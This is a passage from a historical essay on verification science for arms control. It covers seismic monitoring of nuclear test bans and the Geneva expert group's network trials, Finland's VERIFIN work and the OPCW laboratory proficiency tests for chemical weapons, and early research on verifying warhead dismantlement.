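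The United States even kept secret some data that the Soviet Union was apparently willing to publish. In 1989 a Soviet journal listed the yields of many past explosions. A Norwegian station had recorded four of the more recent ones well enough to compare, and all four seismic measurements agreed with the published yields to within 30 percent. The Soviet Union had also given the United States the yields of five earlier tests and of its 1988 joint test, so keeping them secret could not have hidden them from the Soviet government. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union had agreed to their release, but the American government refused, and a lawsuit to obtain them ended when the Soviet Union dissolved.

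By the 1980s, money and data had produced a verification capability that much of the scientific community believed in. The American executive branch did not accept the results for years, although it had paid for much of the work. Open publication gave Congress a second opinion and preserved a record that others could check, but it did not compel anyone in power to agree. In a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026), Richards returned to the problem of policy makers who reject conclusions that the technical community strongly holds.

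### Access to the International Monitoring System

The same choice came up with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1997, as its sensor network was taking shape, scientists did not know whether they would be allowed to use the data. The National Academies' *U.S. Research Infrastructure* argued that they should be. If earthquake and ocean scientists could use the records, agencies with no role in arms control would have a reason to pay for research on them. Researchers could also try new methods on real signals at a shared test facility. At the time, visitors to the prototype data centre could do only limited work with the data.

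Access matters politically because the treaty leaves judgement to governments, so they need people who can interpret the data. NORSAR does this for Norway, and Ringdal and colleagues explain that its assessments contain details the treaty's secretariat has no mandate to provide. A country without such an institute has to rely on another government's word or on what independent scientists publish.

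Independent scientists can also correct a government that has many experts of its own. In August 1997 CIA analysts told senior officials that a tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Russian Arctic test site, came from a nuclear explosion. American officials questioned Russia, which denied the claim and demanded an apology. The CIA's director then appointed a panel of outside experts, who said an earthquake or a conventional explosion might have caused the tremor, as RFE/RL reported.

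Today every government that has signed the treaty can receive the network's data, and researchers can apply to the treaty organisation to use it under contract. Anyone can get records from stations that also belong to the Global Seismographic Network. Applying for data is less convenient than ordering WWSSN film, but the system is far more open than the Air Force's network was.

### What deserves to stay secret

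Governments have good reasons to classify some verification research. If monitors published the sensitivity of every station, including secret ones, a state planning a decoupled test could look for the place where monitoring was weakest and calculate how large a cavity it needed. Uncertainty about the sensors deters cheating, and publishing these details would reduce that uncertainty.

Harmless facts can also reveal secrets when someone combines them. The American government kept most of its test yields classified but announced the depth of nearly every test in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh noticed that engineers usually buried a device at about 450 feet multiplied by the cube root of its yield in kilotons, which puts a 150-kiloton test at about 2,400 feet (730 metres). They used the announced depths to reconstruct the pattern of American testing over two decades, as a foreign intelligence service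 could also have done. They compared this with the Soviet pattern and concluded that Soviet weapon design was following the American path five to ten years behind.

On-site monitoring raised a similar worry. In 1986 the Energy Department, which ran the American tests, feared that Soviet inspectors would learn about sensitive experiments, including some for missile defence (Gordon, 1986, *Arms-Test Curbs Set Off a Dispute*). Other officials thought this fear was exaggerated, and the CIA wanted to collect even more data from the Soviets.

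Keeping a calibration secret is harder to defend, because an innocent state cannot use a secret formula to show that it complied, even if its accuser can use it to detect cheating. *U.S. Can't Tell if Russia Cheats on Test Ban*, a newspaper column of about 1982 in the CIA's files, reported that the United States had secretly changed its method in 1978, in effect doubling the size of test it would accept. Soviet tests then grew, and intelligence officials suspected a leak. If there was one, the Soviet Union had learned how large its tests could be before the United States would object. Otherwise, it could not know which of its legal tests the Americans would count as violations.

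Governments can also protect weapon secrets without withholding all calibration data. The treaty's protocol envisaged disclosing two yields per testing area, which would reveal far less than a full list. Governments can share sensitive methods too when they want to. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers New Plan on A-Tests* reports that in March 1986 Reagan invited Soviet scientists to Nevada to examine an American technique for measuring yields, and said that the United States had already given the Soviet Union detailed technical information.

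A reasonable rule is to publish whatever another party would need to repeat a judgement, and to classify what would mainly help it to evade detection or copy a weapon. For a test ban, this would mean roughly the following:

| Publish | Keep secret |
|---|---|
| Methods and formulas, including the constants | Locations and working condition of undeclared sensors |
| Error rates on known events, including failures | Sensitivity of secret stations to particular sites |
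| Yields of a few calibration explosions at each site | Weapon designs and yields that calibration does not need |
| Records from shared stations | Agents, intercepts and other intelligence sources |

Deciding whether to publish a general weakness is difficult. American scientists disclosed the theory of decoupling in 1959, which helped any future cheater but also led to experiments that measured the effect. A sponsor could reasonably delay publishing a new weakness while it looks for a remedy, as long as it sets a release date. If an accusation depends on evidence that must stay secret, the government can let outside experts examine the evidence and publish their conclusion, as the CIA did after the Novaya Zemlya tremor.

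## Testing a monitoring system jointly before the treaty

Publishing a result lets foreign scientists check it, but their governments may still distrust a monitoring system that another country designed and runs. From 1976 to 1996, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to design one together, for a test ban treaty that did not yet exist. They tested it three times with real stations, and much of the third version became the seismic part of the International Monitoring System.

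### The Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden proposed the group, and the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where governments negotiated arms control, created it on 22 July 1976. Governments appointed the members to work out how countries could pool seismic data to help verify a comprehensive ban, and left the negotiation to diplomats. The group's fourth report, the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986), quotes a further mandate from August 1979 to write detailed instructions for a trial of the system and keep developing it.

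Experts from 27 member states of the conference and five other countries took part under the 1979 mandate. The United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Iran signed up for the first full test. Every report needed unanimous agreement, so any government could block the text. For the fourth report, the members exempted seven appendices of national findings from this rule, which let a country record its own view without holding up the rest.

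Sweden, which belonged to neither military alliance, supplied both chairmen, Ulf Ericsson and, from 1983, Ola Dahlman. Norway was only an observer at the conference, but Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was the group's scientific secretary for all 20 years. According to Ringdal and colleagues, Norway contributed more than 100 working papers. In 1978 its foreign minister offered the country's large array as a station for any future treaty. A workshop on the arrays in June 1985 drew 84 people from 41 countries, and the Norwegian government chartered a plane to bring delegates from Geneva.

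Norway was a member of NATO, and ARPA had paid for its arrays, so a Soviet official could reasonably have seen NORSAR as an American listening post. Letting foreign experts visit was probably the best way to address that suspicion. Chinese experts came in September 1986 and Soviet experts in May 1987. According to his hosts, one of the Soviet visitors, Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy, told his colleagues that the new small array was "amazing". The Soviet visit was itself a change, because Soviet members of the group had attended no technical workshops outside Geneva for many years.

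### The first test: readings by telex

The group published its first design in March 1978. More than 50 observatories would send two kinds of data to international centres. Level I data were a few measurements of each signal, such as its arrival time and amplitude. Level II data were mainly recorded waveforms, which a station would send only when asked about a particular event. Level I messages were short enough to send over the telex-based network that weather services used for forecasts and observations. After small trials in 1980 and 1981, the World Meteorological Organization opened this network to regular seismic traffic in December 1983.

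| Test | Full-scale operation | Countries | Stations | Data | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | October to December 1984 | 37 | 75 | Readings only | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington |
| Second | April to June 1991 | 34 | 60 | Readings and waveform segments | Moscow, Stockholm, Washington, Canberra |
| Third | January 1995 to February 2000 | 60 | 43 primary, 90 auxiliary (1996) | Continuous waveforms from primary stations | Arlington, Virginia |

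In 1984 an analyst at each station typically measured the signals on a paper record and wrote the measurements in a standard code. The national weather centre sent the message through a series of relay points to the three data centres, which compiled lists of events. According to the Conference on Disarmament report, the centres received 74 percent of the messages at first and 83 percent after asking for the missing ones. The rate was 96 percent for Europe and 40 percent for Peru.

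Poor organisation was probably the largest cause. Some countries put the wrong headings on their messages or announced too late that they were taking part. Telex operators split long messages into pages, as they always had, which stopped the newer automatic receivers. The three centres requested missing messages independently, so stations sent the same ones several times. Two weeks was far too little time to prepare. The coordinator, Peter McGregor of Australia, found many of the faults through unplanned weekly reports from participants.

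Staff were also overloaded. New Zealand's Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus during the test, and other stations had hundreds of quarry blasts to report. Only 15 of the 75 stations attempted the full list of measurements.

Seismologists learned little about the Earth from these problems, but a treaty network would have met all of them. A small trial among three well-equipped institutes would have exposed few of them, which is the best argument for a full-scale rehearsal. The small trials were still worth doing first, because they showed that the telex network could carry the data.

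### The second test: four centres with four answers

Like the old earthquake bulletins, the first design gave the data centres an analyst's readings but usually not the recorded waveforms. The Soviet Union and its allies had preferred to move in small steps. In July 1986, a little over a year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador Victor Israelyan suggested using waveforms much more. The group redesigned the system around waveforms in its fifth report, in 1989.

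This time the testing built up gradually, with a communications trial in the autumn of 1990 and then a week-long trial with 24 countries, according to a Conference on Disarmament progress report (1991). The main phase began in April 1991 and collected 42 days of data. The report describes more than 80,000 waveform segments from 47 stations. The communications mostly worked very well, including a satellite link between Moscow and Washington that opened a week after the start.

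The analysis went less well. About a fifth of the signal readings arrived late, and the centres left more than half of the readings unmatched to any event. Half the stations were in or around Europe, so the network picked up many small blasts there and missed much elsewhere. The four centres also disagreed. Only about 40 percent of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four, and 60 percent by at least three.

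Having several centres was politically attractive because no government had to depend on a rival's analysts. But if the centres produced different lists, a government could choose the one that suited it. North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center* reports that reconciling the four centres' outputs proved very complex, and that one major conclusion was that a single centre would be better.

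### The third test and the prototype data centre

The United States offered to host the single centre in Arlington, Virginia, and paid for it. The centre grew out of the Center for Seismic Studies, which ARPA already funded. Ringdal and colleagues report that it had about 50 staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. According to the National Research Council, the centre absorbed most of ARPA's remaining seismic budget in the early 1990s, and university involvement in test ban research had diminished as ARPA concentrated on building systems.

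Each country now ran a national data centre that connected its stations to Arlington. Primary stations sent all their data continuously, while auxiliary stations supplied data on request so that analysts could locate an event more accurately. NORSAR helped other countries build the connections (NORSAR, 1996).

The centre was on American soil and ran American software, which might have revived the old distrust. The group dealt with this by giving every participant access to the data and results, and by bringing in visitors from more than 30 countries to work on the centre's development, operation or evaluation. One of them, NORSAR's chief analyst Bernt Hokland, spent eight months there in 1995 and was later a lead analyst at the treaty's data centre in Vienna for seven years.

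NORSAR also supplied the idea behind the most important software, which groups detections from the worldwide network by the event that caused them. The older approach was to guess a location and search for combinations of detections that fitted it. NORSAR's method, generalized beamforming, covers the Earth with a grid, of 2,562 points in the global version. For each point, the computer calculates when waves from there would reach each station and counts the detections that match. If enough match, it declares an event. The Arlington centre introduced software based on this method in March 1996.

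Analysts still rejected about half of the events the computer proposed, and they added about a tenth of the events in the final bulletin themselves. In May 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently, and their results differed mainly for events so small that the network could barely detect them. That was a great improvement on 1991, though both teams worked at the same centre with the same tools.

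North and Stead worked for the contractor that ran the centre, so their praise of it should be read with some caution, but the centre's output is easy to check. It issued a bulletin for every day from January 1995 to February 2000, apart from one week in May 1995 when its database failed. The bulletins listed 99,212 events. The work then moved to Vienna, where it was done with software that the United States had donated.

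### What went into the treaty

Negotiations on the comprehensive ban began in January 1994. That March, the group presented its plan for the third test to the negotiators, who adopted its main features, including the single data centre and the division into primary and auxiliary stations. The group's final report, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), says that 32 of the treaty's 50 primary seismic stations were taking part in the test by August 1996. Only 38 of the 120 auxiliary stations were taking part, because too many of the auxiliary stations used in the test were in Europe, North America and Australia. The report also listed unfinished work, such as proving that nobody had tampered with the data.

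NORSAR (1996) called seismic monitoring the best developed of the treaty's four monitoring methods, and gave much of the credit to the group. Governments had shared little about the other three, which detect radioactive particles and gases, infrasound, and sound in the ocean. For example, Norway had hosted an infrasound station at Karasjok in the late 1960s under an intelligence arrangement with the United States, which became public only in 1997. When the negotiators formed a group of monitoring experts in late 1994, its members first had to establish what these three methods could do.

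They still agreed on 80 radionuclide stations, 60 infrasound stations and 11 hydroacoustic stations in less than two years. So governments can agree on a monitoring network without 20 years of joint testing. But the Arlington centre had very little suitable infrasound data to practise on, and the first infrasound array built for the treaty network didn't join it until December 1999, whereas most of the primary seismic stations had been working before anyone signed.

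The best evidence that governments thought the seismic network would work is that Russia bargained over where to put its stations. Russia would have had little reason to do so if it had thought the network ineffective. In January 1996 it objected that the planned network would monitor its test site at Novaya Zemlya better than the American site in Nevada, and proposed a primary station at each of the five nuclear powers' test sites. The five governments settled on a new array about 250 kilometres from the Nevada site and a better station in Kazakhstan, near the Chinese test site.

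### The Joint Verification Experiment

While the Geneva group was redesigning its system, the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about whether Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. In 1988 each country set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site and let the other measure it there. The American test took place in Nevada on 17 August and the Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

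Both sides used two methods. The first measured the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion. For the American version, CORRTEX, technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole near the device. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and pulses sent along it showed how quickly it was getting shorter. A larger explosion drives a faster shock, so the rate of shortening gave the yield without assumptions about the rock hundreds of kilometres down. The second method recorded seismic waves at distant stations.

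The two explosions had similar yields, but the small array in Norway recorded P-wave magnitudes of 5.1 for Nevada and 6.9 for Kazakhstan. Magnitudes from a single array are unreliable, but the difference was in the direction seismologists had predicted. NORSAR had a better measure in Lg, the waves trapped in the Earth's crust, which the American seismologist Otto Nuttli had proposed in 1986 for estimating Soviet yields. A year later NORSAR found that explosions in the southern part of the Soviet site produced unusually strong P-waves for their Lg. The 1988 Soviet explosion was in that part, and its Lg magnitude of 5.97 was consistent with the legal limit.

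In 1990 the American government was still saying that past evidence suggested some violations, so Ringdal and colleagues go too far when they write that no sign of controversy over yields remained after the experiment. But the experiment did lead to a new protocol to the Threshold treaty, which the two governments signed in June 1990. It gave each side the right to measure the other's tests above 50 kilotons, either near the explosion or with seismometers in the other's country. The governments also signed a protocol to the companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions. Both treaties took effect that December, by which time the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

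The shock-wave measurement added little to what seismologists already knew. Its advantage was that each government had made it with its own instruments. However, governments that let each other's technicians work beside a nuclear device have already decided they want some kind of agreement, so the experiment can't fully explain why they agreed to the protocols.

### Did joint work build agreement or fill time?

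There is a good case that the Geneva group mostly kept governments busy without bringing a ban closer. The United States refused to resume talks on a comprehensive ban in 1982, but it took part in the group's 1984 test. In June 1985 President Reagan sent NORSAR a letter congratulating it on its new array. Supporting seismology was cheap and committed him to nothing. The Soviet Union could likewise take part for a decade while favouring small steps.

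The timing also makes it hard to argue that the tests changed anyone's mind about a ban. The Soviet position in the group changed after Gorbachev took power, and negotiations began after the Cold War had ended and Moscow, Washington and London had stopped testing. Neither development is easy to trace to the seismologists' findings, and most of the people who credit the group with the treaty's success were members of the group.

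Even if the group existed to fill time, its work was useful. When governments did want a treaty, they had a tested design and, within a year, a working data centre. The group probably shortened the negotiations and improved the network, and its work made it harder for opponents to say that monitoring was impossible.

It might have achieved this sooner with different members. In 1986 a private American organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, installed seismometers near the Soviet test site by arrangement with Soviet scientists, while the two governments were still at odds. Private scientists can move quickly because they need fewer people's permission. But they could not have connected dozens of national networks or obtained official use of the weather services' circuits, and no government would have had to consider their design. A sponsor that can afford both should probably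 let private groups try what governments won't yet allow, and use an official group for anything that has to become part of a treaty.

The narrow mandate also had a drawback. In 1991 the group acknowledged that it had not yet addressed how to identify the source of a seismic event, although it called the subject crucial for states monitoring a ban. Avoiding the subject made consensus easier, because identifying a source could lead to an accusation. The treaty's negotiators similarly left the final judgement to governments.

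Technical cooperation did not bring every participant into the treaty. India and Iran had signed up for the 1984 test, but in August 1996 they were the most vocal opponents of the final text in Geneva. India wanted a commitment to nuclear disarmament within a fixed time and objected to the rules for the treaty's entry into force. After failing to get these changes, it refused to let the treaty list any monitoring stations on its territory.

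## Writing standard methods and qualifying laboratories

Seismologists in many countries can independently record the same nuclear test, but inspectors leave a chemical plant with a few small samples, and other governments have to accept what a laboratory finds in them. A chemical weapons ban therefore required chemists to agree beforehand on how to analyse samples and which laboratories could do it well. A Finnish research project did much of this work before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed.

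### Why Finland's foreign ministry paid for chemistry

The project began in 1973 under Professor Jorma K. Miettinen, with money from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. The Convention opened for signature 20 years later. In 1994 the project became the Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, or VERIFIN, a unit of the University of Helsinki's chemistry department. According to VERIFIN, the ministry still provides most of its funding and chairs its board.

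Scientists from East and West were already meeting to discuss how to verify a ban when the project started, and SIPRI's *Chemical Disarmament* (1973) came out of those meetings. But most laboratories that knew how to detect nerve agents were military and had reasons to keep their methods secret. The University of Helsinki's *Marjatta Rautio*, a profile of VERIFIN's first director, calls the project the first research of this type outside the military and says its value lay in its openness. The university is praising its own institute, but the reasoning is sound. A neutral country without chemical weapons could publish whatever it learned about detecting them, and could deal with Moscow and Washington on the same terms.

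The project also gave Finland a part in the negotiations. The Committee on Disarmament (1979), which was negotiating the ban in Geneva, listed Finland among its non-members. The committee's *Letter dated 16 July 1979 from the Ambassador (Political Affairs)* (1979) presented a Finnish approach to standardising techniques and reference data for organophosphorus agents, the chemical family that includes the nerve agents. Keisalo (1980), in *Letter Dated 18 March 1980 Addressed to the Chairman*, then asked for Finland to take part in the committee's new working group on chemical weapons. The timing suggests that the ministry funded the project for diplomatic influence as well as chemistry. This would fit *Finland and Arms Control*, in which Tuomioja (2013), a later foreign minister, says that Finland prefers multilateral institutions because everyone gets a hearing in them.

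The ministry's money drew in chemists from other fields. Marjatta Rautio had written her doctorate on barbiturates before Miettinen recruited her. By 1992 she was training Iraqi chemists at Al Muthanna to measure sarin while the United Nations supervised Iraq's chemical disarmament.

The programme was cheap, at least in later years. The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *VERIFIN Training Programme on Verification of Chemical Weapons* (2011) puts the ministry's average contribution at about €850,000 a year, a little under half the budget of VERIFIN, which then had 17 staff. The earlier project probably cost less, because it had no treaty duties and no training programme until 1990. By comparison, the prototype data centre for the test ban cost an estimated $30 million a year.

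More than half of the €850,000 came from the development aid budget. The consultants who wrote the evaluation questioned this use of aid money. They thought the training was good, but found that developing countries worried more about pollution than about chemical weapons. They recommended that the treaty's own organisation pay for any training that directly served the treaty.

### The Blue Books

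Between 1977 and 1994 the project published 22 volumes of results, which chemists call the Blue Books. VERIFIN's *Blue Book* lists them in eight series. Together the volumes cover the systematic identification of chemical warfare agents, ways of finding traces of them, standard procedures, computer techniques, training, and trials in which laboratories in several countries analysed the same samples.

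Finland presented the books in Geneva as contributions to the talks. Hynninen (1992) sent the seventeenth volume to the conference with *Letter Dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland* and asked for it to circulate as an official document. Copies went to members and invited non-members, in English only. The volume reported a trial with laboratories from 15 countries, and Hynninen called it a joint contribution of all of them. Few delegates probably read the book closely, but many could ask a chemist at home whether it was right, and that chemist might well have helped produce the results.

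The last Blue Book, in 1994, collected recommended operating procedures, which are step-by-step instructions for preparing and analysing samples. VERIFIN brought out modernised editions in 2011, 2017 and 2023. The first came after 17 years, a long gap in a field where instruments change quickly. VERIFIN's *The New Blue Book* reports that more than 70 authors and reviewers from 22 laboratories worked on the 2017 edition, which added procedures for biomedical samples and for the poison ricin. The 2023 edition runs to 1,293 pages and, according to the University of Helsinki's *The Finnish Blue Book is a unique manual* (2023), involved more than 100 people from 30 laboratories. Two of the laboratories were Chinese and several were American, but none was Russian.

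### How a laboratory analyses a piece of concrete

From 1989 the Finnish project coordinated a yearly "round robin", a trial in which every laboratory receives the same samples without knowing what is in them. TNO, a Dutch research organisation with a defence laboratory, supplied the 1991 samples. *Preparation and analysis of samples for the third Round Robin verification exercise* (Wils, 1992) describes how TNO's chemists imitated an inspection of a military site using army paint, concrete and window rubber from a car dump.

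One sample was a piece of concrete weighing about 22 grams. The chemists dripped on 0.56 milligrams of thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas breaks down, and a similar amount of a related compound, or about 25 parts per million of each. They added 40 times as much diesel fuel, because samples from trial inspections at air bases had contained a lot of oil.

They sealed the piece in a numbered glass bottle and packed it in a wooden box with eight other samples. Three of the nine were clean but weren't labelled as such, so a laboratory that reported a chemical in them would have raised a false alarm. Sixteen of these boxes went by diplomatic mail. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chemicals Analysis* (Mesilaakso, 2005) explains that in a real case the inspectors also code the samples, so that the laboratory doesn't know where they came from.

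TNO also analysed some of the samples itself. Its chemists crushed the concrete, used ultrasound to extract the chemicals into water and spun the mixture to remove the solids. Using acetonitrile, another common solvent, instead recovered only about 30 percent of the thiodiglycol. From rubber, thirty minutes of extraction recovered more than 90 percent of the mustard gas and its by-product, but five minutes could recover less than 30 percent. Two competent laboratories could therefore get very different results from the same sample, which is a strong argument for writing procedures down in so much detail.

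Chemists next separated the chemicals by pumping the liquid through a steel tube packed with fine particles, which held back some compounds longer than others. A mass spectrometer then gave the emerging molecules an electric charge and sorted them by mass. Chemists recognise a compound by the time it takes to emerge and by its pattern of masses.

Another substance might give the same result as thiodiglycol in one such test, so chemists try to confirm the result with a different technique. TNO's second method used a reagent to turn thiodiglycol into a compound that vaporises easily. A gas chromatograph, which carries vapour through a long, narrow tube, could then separate this compound from other substances before another mass spectrometer measured it. In the 1990 round robin, a Canadian defence laboratory also used infrared light and nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms in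 a molecule are arranged but needs more material.

Chemists also need reference samples to compare their measurements with. TNO had pure thiodiglycol in stock and added it to an extract of clean concrete. *Canadian Contribution to the 1990 United Nations Round Robin Analytical Verification Exercise* (D'Agostino, Hancock and colleagues, 1991) describes a group of compounds, called dioctyl methylphosphonates, that nobody had reported before. The Canadian chemists had to make two of them to be sure of the identification. Laboratories will keep having to do this, because 15 of the 57 entries in the Convention's schedules, its three lists of chemicals, are whole families with a very large number of members.

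The final step is to write a report with enough data for another chemist to check the result. The Canadian team spent about 170 working hours analysing 29 samples and another 70 hours writing up the results. The organisers had told the team so little that it had to draft its own objectives for the exercise. The team decided to put very little emphasis on whether anyone had violated the treaty, because that was for the inspectors to determine from all the laboratories' data.

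The analysis of TNO's concrete shows why that was sensible. It found triethanolamine, an ingredient of one type of nitrogen mustard, which nobody had put there on purpose. Triethanolamine is also a common cement additive, so a government could draw the wrong conclusion from its presence even if the laboratory had identified it correctly.

### Chemicals that outlast the weapon

Inspectors may reach a site weeks after somebody has used or removed a chemical weapon, and by then the agent itself may be gone. TNO's chemists put mustard gas on painted metal and could recover less than 10 percent of it after 15 minutes, probably because the rest had evaporated. They also put thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas, on concrete and could still recover about half of it five weeks later.

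A stable breakdown product can therefore be evidence of a weapon that is no longer there, but researchers have to find out which products last in which materials. TNO also tested mustard gas sulphone on rubber and could not recover any after three days. The Convention's second schedule includes breakdown products and ingredients as well as some toxic chemicals, so inspectors can look for all of them.

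### Blind tests and designated laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, sends samples only to laboratories it has designated. Its preparatory staff ran a first comparison test in 1994, before the Convention took effect. By September 1997, less than five months after it took effect, laboratories had completed three official proficiency tests.

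The latest one with published results, the 58th, ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Chemists in South Korea prepared samples containing seven chemicals, including thiodiglycol and triethanolamine, and a Spanish laboratory helped to evaluate the answers. OPCW (2026) reports these grades for the 25 regular participants:

| Grade | Result | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identified all seven chemicals, with sufficient data | 12 |
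| B | Six of the seven | 8 |
| C | Identified more than it missed | 3 |
| D | Fewer than half | 2 |

Most of the laboratories that lost marks had found the chemicals. Twenty-two of the 25 named all seven, but ten of those 22 did not supply enough data for every chemical. A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven but got credit for none, so it received a D. Giving credit only for identifications backed by enough data is strict, and it is a good rule for verification because an accused government will want to see the evidence.

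OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) sets out the conditions for designation:

- The laboratory has a quality system and accreditation under an international standard.
- It has taken part in at least three of the last five tests.
- Its last three grades are three A's, or two A's and a B.

Designated laboratories must normally take a test every calendar year. One that does badly may be suspended or lose its designation, and in either case the OPCW stops sending it real samples. In March 2026 there were 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries, and four of the laboratories were suspended. Laboratories at well-known institutions can also do badly. The Japanese army's chemical school, for example, got a C, a C and a B on its last three tests.

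A weakness of the tests is that the laboratories know when they are being tested. At VERIFIN, staff stop all other work and spend two weeks on the samples. In Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*, a British defence chemist describes working weekends to meet a 15-day deadline. The grades therefore show a laboratory's best work, and its routine work may be worse. But laboratories would probably treat real samples from an alleged attack the same way they treat test samples.

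The tests also give governments a reason to believe each other's chemists. Chinese, Iranian, Russian and American laboratories all got A's in the 58th test, which was blind, so none of these governments has to take another's word that its laboratories are competent. That is better evidence of belief than the praise foreign delegates gave seismology in 1969, although governments that accept a test may still reject a particular result.

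### How much of this was Finland's doing

The Finnish work contributed to how the treaty is carried out in several ways. The round robins led to the official tests, and with help from VERIFIN and TNO, the OPCW revised its rules for grading those tests (OPCW, 1998). According to OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents*, the procedures in the Blue Books were meant as a basis for accreditation and as guidelines for designated laboratories. VERIFIN has also trained OPCW inspectors, and by 2013 it had trained more than 900 chemists from developing countries.

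VERIFIN's part in the OPCW's reference data is harder to judge. The Finns began a database called VERIFY in 1988, and the University of Helsinki says the OPCW adopted it as the official reference database. At VERIFIN's 40th anniversary, Tuomioja said only that the institute had actively helped create and update the OPCW's database.

Finland's main contribution was to organise the comparison and publish the results, year after year, when no treaty required it. Finland did not invent the instruments, and Dutch, Canadian and other defence laboratories knew a great deal about the agents. To be designated, a laboratory has to be accredited and get the right answers, but it does not have to follow the Blue Books. Another country could have organised the comparison, but Finland had started early and had few military secrets at stake.

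The project is much less likely to have caused the Convention. Negotiations had begun in 1968, five years before the project, and Finland had been publishing its results for most of a decade before the talks made much progress. SIPRI attributes that progress to several developments. In 1984 the negotiators agreed on the basic structure of a draft, based on an American proposal. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran made a treaty more urgent. Then East–West relations improved, and between 1986 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged detailed information on their stockpiles and committed to destroying them under verification. The United States also agreed to end a production programme it had started in 1987. The threat of chemical attack in the 1991 Gulf War helped the negotiators finish in September 1992.

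The chemical industry mattered too, because the treaty would open civilian plants to inspectors. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, industry representatives told governments that they supported a ban. Analytical chemistry could help protect their companies' commercial secrets. Inspectors' instruments can now work in a "blinded" mode that reveals only the chemicals relevant to the inspection.

Moss argues in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* that verification has been an overriding concern for most delegations in recent disarmament talks. The hardest disagreements were over how far verification should go, including how much access inspectors should have, and better sample analysis could not settle them. Without the Finnish project, the Convention would probably still have opened for signature at about the same time. But it would have started with fewer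 laboratories that had practised together, and the OPCW would have had to write and test its procedures while inspections were under way.

### The Syrian samples

After the chemical attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, on 21 August 2013, a United Nations mission collected samples there and the OPCW chose four laboratories to analyse them. Finland Abroad's *Finland has a strong role in the dismantling of Syrian chemical weapons* names VERIFIN as one of the four. This disclosure is unusual because the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* states that the organisation does not reveal which laboratories contribute to particular cases.

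That October Tuomioja said it was certain that somebody had used chemical weapons on a large scale in Damascus. He also blamed the Syrian government, saying that only it had enough of the agents and the means to deliver them. That judgement depended on knowledge of Syria's arsenal as well as on the laboratory findings. Governments also acted without waiting for the laboratories. On 14 September, two days before the United Nations published its mission's findings, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons.

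Chemists are now trying to help establish who was responsible. Impurities in a sample can show how someone made the agent, but only if different laboratories measure them the same way. *Interlaboratory development and proposition for a new quality control sample* (Säde, Delaporte and colleagues, 2023) proposed a standard mixture that laboratories could use to check that their measurements agree. VERIFIN led the study, 50 years after the Finnish project began.

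## Rehearsing inspections of secret objects: warhead dismantlement

Inspectors watching a country dismantle its nuclear warheads would need to confirm that a sealed container held a real warhead while learning almost nothing else about it, whereas chemists who analyse samples for the OPCW report as much data as they can. No treaty has yet required this kind of inspection, but governments have funded research on the problem since the 1960s. Since 2008, nuclear and non-nuclear states have also rehearsed such inspections together, in exercises with imitation bombs and fictional countries.

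### Two ways to cheat

A state that has promised to destroy a warhead could show inspectors the real one and then divert parts of it during dismantlement. Inspectors guard against this with a chain of custody, using seals, cameras and searches to account for the object at every moment. The state could also present a fake at the start, let inspectors watch technicians dismantle it, and keep the real warhead. Researchers call this the initialisation problem, and even a perfect chain of custody does not solve it.

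Inspectors checking that a warhead has been dismantled cannot examine it closely. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises from helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and forbids its other members from accepting such help. A British official who showed a Norwegian inspector a warhead's design could put both countries in breach. The United States and Russia both know how to build warheads, but neither wants the other to study its designs.

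*The Disarmament Laboratory* (Plant, 2019) describes Project CLOUD GAP, an American research project that ran from 1963 to 1967 and ended with a field test of whether inspectors could tell that fissile material had come from a real weapon. The researchers concluded that inspectors would almost certainly need to learn something about the weapon's design. Much of the later research has looked for ways to verify weapons without revealing their design.

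### The Trilateral Initiative

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material around the world, began working on how the agency could monitor plutonium and uranium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, explains that monitoring could begin much sooner if inspectors could check the material while its shapes and compositions were still secret. Under a separate agreement, each country was to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapon plutonium, and processing it into a form that was no longer secret would take about 20 years. A state could not withdraw material once it had submitted it for monitoring.

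The experts reviewed every measurement method they could think of, starting with those the IAEA already used, and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They agreed to hide the data and show only whether an object passed certain thresholds.

By late 2001 the lawyers were on the ninth draft of a model agreement, and officials were arranging contracts for a measuring system at the Mayak storage facility in Russia. The ministers responsible planned to meet again in September 2002 to oversee implementation, but by that month the new administrations in Washington and Moscow had decided to end the initiative. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative on the IAEA Verification* (2014), a seminar report from a Vienna research centre, they concluded that it had been a success and that each state could now negotiate its own agreement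 with the IAEA. Neither state went on to negotiate one.

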